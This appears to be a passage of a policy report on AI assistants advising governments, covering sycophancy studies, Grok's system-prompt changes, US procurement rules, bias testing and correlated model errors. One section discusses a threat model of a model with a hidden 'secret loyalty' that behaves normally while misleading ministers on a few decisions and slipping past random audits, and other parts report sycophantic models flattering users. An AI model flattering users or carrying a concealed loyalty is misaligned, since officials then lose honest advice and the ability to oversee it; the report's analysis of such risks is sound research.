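The answers contradict each other less than they appear to. Lee's answer was mostly about whether the president has the legal power to invite the chiefs, while the opposition's answers were about whether using it would be wise. An ordinary legal adviser could have given both answers, because the president can have the power and still be unwise to use it.

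Na may be right about Lee's question, but the answer she got does not prove it. Yi's account does not include Lee's exact prompt, and the same prompt can produce different answers by chance. In *이재명, '중수청장 국무회의 참석' 비난에 제미나이 답변으로 반박*, HuffPost Korea reporter 김 (2026) describes asking Gemini how to view the chiefs' attendance in light of the Constitution and the Act. The first answer gave arguments for and against attendance. After a restart, the answer to the same question came close to calling attendance a poison pill for the investigators' independence.

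This randomness makes it easy to find a convenient answer. If a neutral question produces a favourable answer a quarter of the time, someone who asks it eight times has a 90% chance (1 − 0.75⁸) of getting at least one to post. There is no evidence that Lee or Na did this. A newspaper could test Na's accusation by putting both politicians' questions to Gemini fifty times each, in fresh conversations, and publishing all the answers.

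Lee said he had cited Gemini to show that his critics were contradicting basic logic and facts, not because he lacked the answer. His public relations secretary, Sung Ki-hong, told reporters that Lee had not asked AI how to govern and "only checked facts on laws with the AI". Sung's description fits the part about who supervises the agencies, but not the part that calls the other side's argument sophistry, which is a judgment rather than a legal fact.

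Lee had started ordering agency chiefs to attend the previous December, so Gemini did not give him the idea. There is no sign that its answer made him more confident. He used it as outside support for a position he already held. In a Korea Herald column, *Stop saying these things about AI*, Lim (2026) objected that South Korea already has ministries that interpret statutes and many constitutional scholars. Their opinions would have carried more weight, although a president can also look for scholars who agree with him.

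In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026), her full replies to a Korean journalist, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson wrote that the more powerful a person is, the more important it is that a network of other people holds that power to account. She also wrote that there is "no simple way to surveil for good use". In her view, a leader who uses AI for a sensitive decision has to follow both the rules for using AI well and the rules for making sensitive decisions well.

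Bryson also thinks leaders should say where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. Lee did better on this than most leaders, since he named the system and posted its answer. But he didn't include his prompt, as Bryson did when she showed an AI-generated image in a talk. If he had, anyone could have repeated his question.

### What agreement does to users

Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models sided with users. They used 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which the community had decided the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of the posts. Reddit users are not always right, but leniency alone would probably not lead a model to reverse half of these verdicts.

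In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, those who had a sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who had a non-sycophantic one, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may be part of the reason. A minister in a dispute with the Treasury could easily have a similar conversation.

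Users' confidence can also rise during ordinary use. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, participants tried to work out the rule behind sets of numbers. Those who used a GPT model with its default behaviour became 5.4 points more confident on average between the first and third rounds, though individuals varied widely. Suppose the rule is "any rising numbers" and a user guesses "even numbers rising by two". An assistant that supplies 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 seems to confirm the guess, and the user never sees a set like 3, 7, 50, which fits the rule but not the guess.

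*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against the fear that assistants make people more extreme. In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions, drawn from 30 kinds that included investments, gifts and support for public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without AI, after chatting with an ordinary assistant, or after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

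The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the assistant to push people apart. A more sycophantic assistant brought people together less, but it didn't leave them further apart than people who had no AI.

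Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people learn something from the answers and discount the flattery they have come to expect. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant made people both more accurate and more confident, so a rise in confidence does not by itself indicate harm.

The two studies' results differ partly because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic assistant with a non-sycophantic one and had no group without AI. Their results show that a less sycophantic assistant would be better for people in a conflict, but they do not show that the sycophantic one was worse than no assistant.

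Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable, while Cheng's preferred sycophancy. This may be because people like about as much flattery as current products offer. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent standard questions to 102 other models from 17 companies, the models were on average about as sycophantic as the ordinary assistant in their study, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

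Leaders may still be an exception, because the participants had only just formed their leanings, whereas a minister may have campaigned on a policy for years. Conlon and Schwardmann, summarising work by Rathje and colleagues, report that standard models neither entrenched nor moderated people's attitudes on four highly polarised political issues.

### Entrenchment or steering

If an assistant confirms whatever a leader already thinks, the leader may become harder to talk out of a bad plan. This danger is different from a supplier steering leaders towards its own preferences, because an assistant that tells each leader what they want to hear cannot push them all in the same direction. The power stays with the leader, who can now produce a well-written page supporting the plan without having to persuade any advisers.

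A simple test can separate the two. Ask the assistant about the drinks tax once as a supporter and once as an opponent, and score each answer from −100 (strongly against the tax) to +100 (strongly for it). If S is the score of the answer to the supporter and O is the score of the answer to the opponent, then:

slant = (S + O) ÷ 2

agreement = (S − O) ÷ 2

Suppose one assistant scores +50 when a supporter of the tax asks and −30 when an opponent asks. Its slant is 10 and its agreement is 40. Another scores +45 and +35, so its slant is 40 and its agreement is 5. A minister who supports the tax would see only +50 and +45, and could not tell that the first assistant was agreeing with them while the second would have favoured the tax whoever asked.

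The test needs many repetitions and several styles of prompt. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), for example, repeated its questions with casual, neutral and expert framings.

An assistant may favour the tax because the evidence does, so a slant alone does not prove that anybody is steering the assistant. A slant is more suspicious if it suits the supplier and is missing from rival models, or if it changes after an update when the evidence has not changed.

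Governments could also look for different patterns in how officials behave:

| Observation | Entrenchment | Steering by a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with opposite views use the same assistant | They move further apart | They move in the same direction |
| A minister with the opposite view takes over | The advice changes sides | The advice stays the same |
| The official does not reveal a view | The slant mostly disappears | The slant remains |
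| The office changes supplier | Little changes | The advice may change |

These are the patterns we would expect if a supplier steered everybody the same way. A supplier that targeted a single minister would be harder to recognise. In Conlon and Schwardmann's main result, people with opposite leanings moved towards each other, which fits neither column. We would expect that result if the assistant mostly gave them useful information.

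A supplier's assistant could also combine the two dangers by flattering a minister on most subjects to win trust and then steering the minister on a few. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery increases trust. But Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that flattery made people more receptive to unwelcome information, so for now this combination is only a possibility.

Trump reportedly asked Grok about Venezuela, and Kristersson has used AI for second opinions. Both cases fit entrenchment, where the assistant reinforces what the official already thinks, at least as well as steering, where it moves the official toward a different view. Nobody can tell which occurred without the prompts and the assistants' answers to the same questions asked from the opposing side.

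### Simple remedies

Telling an assistant not to be sycophantic works poorly. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested an instruction that told models not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence the answer. The instruction left sycophancy largely unchanged overall and made some models more sycophantic. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus responded best, but their answers still leaned towards the user's premise.

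Challenging the answer is also an unreliable way to check it. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* cites work that found asking "Are you sure?" can make a model abandon a correct answer, so a minister who sees the assistant back down learns little about which answer was right.

Asking for the opposing case is more promising, since the models that Pradhan and colleagues tested could argue either side well. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people with opposite leanings ended up closer together when the assistant gave a larger share of opposing arguments. That is a correlation, though, and the experiment did not test the effect of asking for those arguments. The minister also has to read the opposing case and be somewhat willing to be persuaded.

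Hiding the minister's view from the assistant is better still. An aide could ask about "a proposal to tax sugary drinks" in a new conversation, without saying who proposed it or what the minister thinks. This is usually easy, but it is hard when the assistant can search the minister's emails and speeches, as Balakrishnan's homemade system can.

When an answer is not immediately evident, Bryson tries several independent models, preferably from different countries. This is a good way to catch one supplier's slant or one model's mistake. It is less useful against sycophancy, because a minister who puts the same leading question to four models may get four agreeable answers. Letting a colleague who opposes the minister's plan write the prompt would probably help more.

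## Who can change what an assistant says

An assistant can simply agree with each minister without anyone directing it, but someone has to direct it for it to steer ministers in a chosen direction. They could do this through any of five parts of the assistant.

| Point of control | Who holds it | How fast a change takes effect | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, who selects the text, and the people who publish it | Months, with the next model | Almost nothing |
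| Post-training | The developer | Days to months, with an update | A release note, if the company writes one |
| System prompt | Whoever operates the assistant, which may be the developer, a reseller or the government | Minutes | Nothing, unless the operator publishes it |
| Retrieval sources | The search provider and whoever connects the documents | Immediately | Citations, if the assistant gives them |
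| Outsiders' material | Anyone who can publish a web page or send an email | As soon as the software finds it | The source, if the user opens it |

### Training data and post-training

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the people who create content, the developers who choose from it to train a model, and the providers who offer that model to users. Most publishers are too small to affect a model trained on much of the web, but a government that controls the press in its own language has a better chance.

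In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment article reviewing the evidence, computer scientist Danaé Metaxa and former White House technology official Alex Engler report that questions in the languages of countries with less press freedom tend to get answers more favourable to those countries' regimes. The likely reason is that state-approved text makes up more of the models' training data in those languages. Censorship can have this effect even if the censors never intended to influence AI. A diplomat who asks about a border dispute in the other country's language may therefore get more of that government's side than one who asks in English.

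Outsiders can rarely check what data a model was trained on. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) notes that OpenAI's published description of GPT-5 mentions only "diverse datasets" from the public internet, business partners, users and the company's own trainers and researchers.

Developers can control what an assistant says more precisely in post-training, and a state can influence the developers. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which Chinese models such as DeepSeek refused to answer on average about 33% of the time on topics politically sensitive in China, a much higher rate than for other models. The refusals suit the Chinese state, but the figure alone does not show whether officials demanded them or the companies were being cautious.

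A refusal is the least dangerous form of censorship for a foreign ministry, because the official sees it and looks elsewhere. A fluent page on Taiwan that omits one side's arguments would do more damage, and refusal rates do not measure such omissions.

Some refusals come from a company's filter, which blocks questions before they reach the model. A government can avoid the filter by running the model on its own computers, but the model will still have any refusals the company trained into it.

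### Grok's instructions

The best-documented changes to a system prompt are those that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made to Grok in 2025. In February, users noticed an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without asking anyone, and that Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the instruction once people pointed it out. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, because users could read the prompt.

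For several hours in May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when someone asked about a baseball player's statistics. In a statement, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. (404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, 2025). The company never said who was responsible, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. It promised to publish its prompts on the software site GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without a review (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

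In early July xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the chatbot then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". Days later Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed a code update that had accidentally brought back old instructions and was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that one of the instructions xAI blamed was missing from the company's published prompt history, and concluded that updating the public record by hand was not good enough.

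xAI's explanations blamed one employee, then an unauthorised change, then a software fault. They may all be true, but they are not very reassuring to a government that buys the product. If they are true, one person could change the answers of a widely used chatbot in the middle of the night without a colleague's approval.

Musk also influenced Grok openly. When it named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", which matches Musk's own view, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

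Musk had less control over Grok's politics as a whole. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok, using prompts xAI had written at different times. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions but to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). Changing one answer overnight is evidently much easier than giving a model a consistent ideology through its prompt.

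The Times also tested a business version of Grok without these instructions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that this version's answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT or Gemini. A department that uses the business version may avoid the slant in the public one. But its own administrators or a contractor can usually add instructions, and a few sentences were enough to change Grok's answers.

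### What the software reads

An assistant's searches can slant its answers without anyone planning it. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts on X before answering some political questions, then gave answers that matched his views. Briefly's *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views* reports that Willison thought the model had probably inferred that Musk's opinions mattered because he owned xAI. xAI then appears to have removed the behaviour by changing the prompt, as AI News' *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* describes.

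Users could catch this because Grok displayed its searches. If an assistant consulted its supplier's policy papers before answering a minister's question about AI regulation, and displayed only the answer, the minister wouldn't know.

Outsiders can also try to influence what an assistant finds. Russia's Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories, is the best-known suspected attempt, and researchers disagree about how much it affects chatbots' answers. The effect probably depends partly on the subject. A planted page about whether sugar causes tooth decay has to compete with thousands of better ones, but if an aide asks how a drinks tax affects shops within ten miles of a border, a soft drinks company that has published three reports on that question could supply most of what the assistant finds.

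Metaxa and Engler cite a late 2025 test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which ten leading models endorsed false news claims 35% of the time. That rate does not by itself show that planting works, because the models could have picked up the claims from planted pages, ordinary gossip or the wording of the question. Assistants can also make errors when given good sources. When the BBC gave four assistants its own articles and asked about the news, 19% of the answers introduced factual errors.

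Aides can at least open the cited page and see who published it. They can spot a soft drinks company's website more easily than they can spot the company's funding of a research institute.

### The US order on "woke AI"

Governments can put pressure on suppliers through what they buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under the first, "truth-seeking", models must be truthful, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

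The neutrality principle only forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments, and it allows even those if the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A company can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt, test results or similar documents, so a disclosed slant may be acceptable. Disclosure protects an aide who uses the assistant and reads what was disclosed, but it does little for the minister who later reads the aide's paper.

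*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to request from every vendor an acceptable use policy, a technical description of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. For riskier uses, agencies may also ask about system prompts, content filters, bias tests, training done abroad, and changes made to satisfy a foreign government. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

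Supporters of the order point to real failures. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. It also cites a model's answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. A writer in City Journal, who helped officials define the problem, argued that the order gives developers a strong incentive to build unbiased models. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate private AI but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

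A government worried about slanted advice should want to know how its suppliers shape a model's answers. The requests for prompts and bias tests would be useful under any president.

Critics mainly object that the government decides what counts as ideology. The order names DEI as a dogma and gives no example from the right. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, argued that companies would in practice have to conform to the administration's ideology. *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem*, from the think tank R Street, raised concerns about government overreach, although R Street praised the administration's wider AI plan. Others thought the order might breach the First Amendment, depending on how agencies applied it, while some analysts found it milder than they had feared, according to Jewish World Review.

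Critics and companies got the purchasing rules changed. In March 2026 the purchasing agency GSA published a draft contract clause that also named DEI as a dogma and let the government suspend a system until the government was satisfied, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). In August four civil society groups objected to a revised draft, warning that terms such as "objectivity" were undefined, so the government could use its own tests to push developers towards its political aims (EPIC (2026)). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that complained about that draft, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

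The final version of the GSA policy drops most references to the principles and the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and it can suspend a model at any time. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, also reports that a supplier pays at most 25% of the order's value towards removing its model after a termination for cause.

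The Pentagon kept closer to the original wording. On 20 October, it sent its buyers contract templates based on both principles and reminded them that compliance is mandatory (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

Hickok, by contrast, criticises the policy as too weak. Vendors assess their own models, complaints usually go to the vendor, and agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Her organisation and others told the budget office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its output on "white genocide" and the Holocaust, but the administration continued to expand its use of Grok.

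If officials can suspend one company's model for "ideological content" while overlooking another's slant, the rule gives them leverage over the first company without making advice more neutral. That company might make its model more cautious about race or climate change to protect a contract. Governments often use much the same models as everyone else, so the change could also affect people outside government.

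### Why slant is hard to measure

GSA's clause requires suppliers to report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases a model's bias. To comply, a company has to compare the model's bias before and after each update, but there is no agreed way to measure bias.

Metaxa and Engler group the practical difficulties under the acronym DEEP. Models are *dynamic*, because their answers vary by chance and companies adjust the models, sometimes without saying so. Their answers are *ephemeral*, so a researcher cannot find out today what a model would have told a minister last March. Models are *embedded* in other software, such as filters, so two products that run on the same model can behave differently. They are also increasingly *personalised*, since many assistants remember a user's job, location and earlier conversations.

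Because a model's answers vary randomly, Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times. Even with 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points if the model's answers favour a drinks tax half the time. Averaging over 100 such questions reduces it to about 2 points, but a strong slant on one question may not show in the average.

Regular testing is also expensive. A weekly test that asks six models about 300 topics, 20 times each, produces 36,000 answers, or almost 1.9 million a year.

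Metaxa and Engler's project, AI Watchman, asks models the same questions every week. It found signs that GPT-4.1 refused more questions about Israel in August 2025. A month later, GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion pills, and returned to normal the following week. The results are preliminary and cannot show the cause, which could be a company decision or a technical accident. A single test in October would have missed the second change. An office that asked about abortion law during that change would have had no way to know that the model was behaving unusually.

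Some tests give models a political questionnaire. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models with three questionnaires. This method makes models easy to compare, but ministers seldom ask an assistant whether it agrees with a political slogan.

Others compare a model's answers to opposite requests. A fair model should, for example, argue for and against a drinks tax equally well. In November 2025 Anthropic released a test of this kind for anyone to use. It has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, according to RealClearMarkets' *Let's Prevent 'Woke AI' Through Evidence, Not Edict* (2025), which argues that the government should encourage shared tests like this rather than dictate acceptable views. But a model could pass the paired test and still push ministers one way when they ask for advice. All six models in Pradhan and colleagues'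 experiment could argue either side, yet they treated a user with an opinion very differently.

Another model usually does the marking, and it can make errors of its own. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which Claude and GPT-5 marked some of the same answers. They disagreed most about Llama 4's answers, partly because GPT-5 sometimes marked a pair of replies as even-handed when one was polite but did not do what the user had asked.

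A third approach is to ask people whether they see bias. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models' answers on contentious topics. Agreement between the parties makes this more convincing than complaints from one side. But the study measures how answers look to readers, who may miss a slant on a subject they know little about.

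A test's format can also create a result. In 2026 the Washington Post tested chatbots for political bias, and claims of a strong left-wing bias spread widely. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* objects that the newspaper forced the models to answer in 30 words or fewer, which leaves little room for the other side. Few users ask for answers that short, although an aide filling one line of a briefing might.

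A disagreement about what a neutral answer would be underlies these problems. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that a model that sticks to the facts can appear biased when the facts favour one side. Metaxa and Engler report that suppliers also have different aims, with Anthropic seeking "even-handedness" and OpenAI emphasising "objectivity". If nine out of ten good studies found that a drinks tax works, an even-handed model might give both sides equal space while an objective one might give the opponents a sentence, so each would fail a test designed for the other.

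A ministry can avoid some of this argument by testing for change. Every week, it could ask its assistant the same 50 questions about the ministry's work, 20 times each, and investigate when the answers change. Some questions should cover subjects in which the supplier has a financial interest, such as AI regulation, because most public tests concentrate on party politics. The ministry should run the test through the accounts and settings its staff use, since results from the public chatbot may not apply to the government's version.

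### Secret loyalties

Regular testing is best at catching a slant that appears often. But in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry about a model that behaves normally almost all the time while secretly serving one person or group. They argue that people who seize power have usually needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that did those jobs and were loyal to one leader would remove that obstacle. If those systems also helped build their successors, they could pass on that loyalty.

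A model that only gives advice could not seize power by itself. But it could give ministers sound advice for years and then mislead them on the few decisions that mattered to whoever it secretly served, such as whether to investigate a company.

Anyone trying to plant such a loyalty would face serious obstacles. They would need access to the model's training and would have to hide the work from colleagues. The loyalty would also have to survive later updates and work on questions its creator could not predict. Grok's uneven political shifts suggest that even an owner who is open about what he wants can struggle to get it. However, xAI made those changes through prompts, and training can shape a model more thoroughly.

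The writing and budget experiments showed that hidden instructions can change an assistant's advice without many users realising. Users discovered the February instruction in Grok because they could read the prompt, but a loyalty put in by training would not appear there.

Inspecting a model's internal activity may help detect a secret loyalty. Pradhan and colleagues could usually tell from this activity which side a model had picked, but they knew which questions to ask and had the model's weights. Someone looking for a secret loyalty would not know which subject to ask about, and most governments don't have the weights of the commercial models they use.

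Ordinary questioning could easily miss it. Suppose the loyalty affects one question in 10,000. An audit with 6,000 different questions, chosen at random, would have about a 55% chance of never touching it:

(1 − 1/10,000)^6,000 ≈ 0.55

Even if the audit did hit the right question, the auditors would have to recognise one misleading answer among thousands.

The changes to Grok and DeepSeek's refusals are not known cases of a secret loyalty in a deployed government assistant. The documented changes to Grok were to its public chatbot. Users spotted one instruction by reading the prompt and others because the answers were so crude. Outsiders would find it much harder to detect a subtle case inside government. Hickok points out that the public cannot see what the government versions of these models contain or how they perform in tests. The government had said that it had no guardrails beyond the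 suppliers' own for the models on USAi, GSA's shared platform.

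## Whether reliance on few models creates a single point of influence

Deliberately planted bias and accidental errors both do more damage when many offices use the same model. Suppose each of 20 ministries has a 5% chance of making a bad decision because its assistant misread the evidence. On average, one ministry will make a bad decision, whether or not they share an assistant. If they use different assistants whose errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one ministry makes a bad decision, but almost no chance that all of them do. If they share an assistant that makes the same mistake everywhere, there is a 95% chance that no ministry makes a bad decision and a 5% chance that all 20 do. A failure across all 20 is harder to recover from, because no ministry is left to notice what the others got wrong.

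### When twenty offices count as two

A cabinet that hears the same view from 20 ministries will probably feel confident in it. How much that agreement is worth depends on r, the correlation between the ministries' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The effective number of independent opinions among n offices is:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Kish (1965). If each office's estimate has error variance s² and the errors are uncorrelated, the average of n estimates has variance s² ÷ n. Errors with correlation r cancel less, which multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r. The formula gives the number of offices with uncorrelated errors whose average would be equally precise.

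For 20 offices, the effective number is about 6.9 if r is 0.1 and about 1.6 if r is 0.6. Asking more offices soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r. At r = 0.6, even a thousand offices have an effective number below 1.7.

The formula is too optimistic if every assistant has the same bias. Correlation measures how errors vary together from one question to the next, so it misses a constant bias. Suppose a drinks tax would really raise £400 million a year, and every assistant overestimates the revenue by £50 million. Each office's estimate also has a random error, typically about £60 million. If those random errors are unrelated, the average of 20 offices' estimates will typically fall within about £13 million of £450 million, and the average of 2,000 within about £1.3 million. Asking more offices would therefore make the Treasury more certain of the wrong figure.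 Asking another ministry would not reveal the error, but comparing old forecasts with what similar taxes raised could.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Nobody seems to have measured r for the advice that ministries give, but researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

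These are rates of agreement, so they can't go into the formula. The study's third test comes closer to providing the correlation the formula needs. Researchers compared 20 models' ratings of how well applicants' résumés fitted various jobs with a person's ratings. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences from the person's ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, which would make 20 offices equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This correlation is probably too high, because whenever the person misjudged a résumé, all the models appeared to err in the same direction.

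More accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same with newer models, which had to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs.

| Models | Average accuracy of one model | r | Effective opinions | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 | 93.3% |
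| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 of 3 | 88.2% |
| All six of these | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 of 6 | 90.0% |
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 of 5 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 of 11 | 91.5% |

Three leading models from three rival companies provided the equivalent of about 1.4 independent opinions. Among the six stronger models, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models, so coming from different companies was almost no sign of independence. The researchers could not establish the cause. They also warn that the figures may not apply to other tasks, and picking the better of two answers is very different from advising on a tax.

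*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar result in a separate test, where nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been unrelated, that would have happened on fewer than one item.

A government should count such joint failures directly if it can because, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out, correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often every model fails at once. If three models are each wrong half the time and no two have correlated errors, all three could be wrong at once a quarter of the time or never.

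### What a second supplier can fix

Polling several assistants and taking the majority view is a weak way to catch mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong mostly chose the same wrong answer, so that answer could outvote the correct one.

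A lawyer who checked the dissenting answer against the statute would often have found it correct. Comparing answers from several assistants is therefore more useful for showing an official where to check than for settling the question by a vote.

Choosing models for their differences doesn't help much either. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models picked for diversity gave the same wrong answer only slightly less often than other groups of similar ability, and the difference could be due to chance. Adding weaker models brings in more independent errors, but in Hossain's test a vote of all eleven models was less accurate than a vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok. A ministry therefore has little reason to buy a worse assistant for variety.

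Using several suppliers works much better against deliberate steering. Suppose one company slants its model's advice on AI regulation by 10 points on a 100-point scale. If 20 offices all use that model, they all shift by 10 points and still agree with each other. If four suppliers serve five offices each, only five offices shift, so the average shift is 2.5 points. Those five offices' papers also differ from the other 15 offices' papers, which gives someone a reason to ask why.

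This protection works only if the products run on different models, which can be hard to confirm when an official record, like the one for the Cabinet Office's Assist, names no major AI developer. It also fails if one party can pressure all the suppliers at once, and a national government is much better placed to do that than any company.

Offices may not choose a variety of models on their own. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses two firms that hire one after the other, in random order, from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own ranking would have given it an independent judgement of the remaining candidates. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions,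 each firm does best to use the algorithm whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

Ministries seldom compete for the same candidate, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but they face a similar incentive. Each office wants the most accurate assistant it can get, and no single office bears the harm when the government loses an independent second opinion.

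The harm may be modest even in hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) put an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. When Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real résumés, employers as a group did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best when they used recent models from several companies, although those models shared more errors than a random selection did. For a government, this is an argument for buying good models from several companies and not worrying much about how different they are.

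### Advice on war and peace

Models that share many mistakes can still give different advice on questions that have no correct answer. The best evidence comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers inserted the names of real countries into the scenarios, which produced 66,473 questions, and asked the models to choose among fixed responses.

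The models differed most on escalation, the only subject where the differences were statistically significant. Alibaba's Qwen2 picked the escalatory option almost 45% of the time, according to CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so much less often. Here too, the company behind a model was a poor predictor of its choices. When threatening force was also an option, the smaller of two Llama models from Meta chose to use force 26 percentage points more often than the larger one.

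The seven models also shared a tendency to recommend less escalation when advising China and Russia than when advising the United States and Britain. If the British Foreign Office had switched from Qwen2 to GPT-4o, it would have received less hawkish advice, but that advice would still have been more hawkish than what GPT-4o gave China.

Newer models differ as well. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 9,514 versions of 151 scenarios, five times each, which produced about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so a model's country of origin doesn't determine how it answers. Almost all of these recommendations were for threats, and every model recommended actual use less than 2% of the time. Of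 the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly on escalation. Nearly all answers opposed a state acquiring nuclear weapons, so no pair differed significantly on that question.

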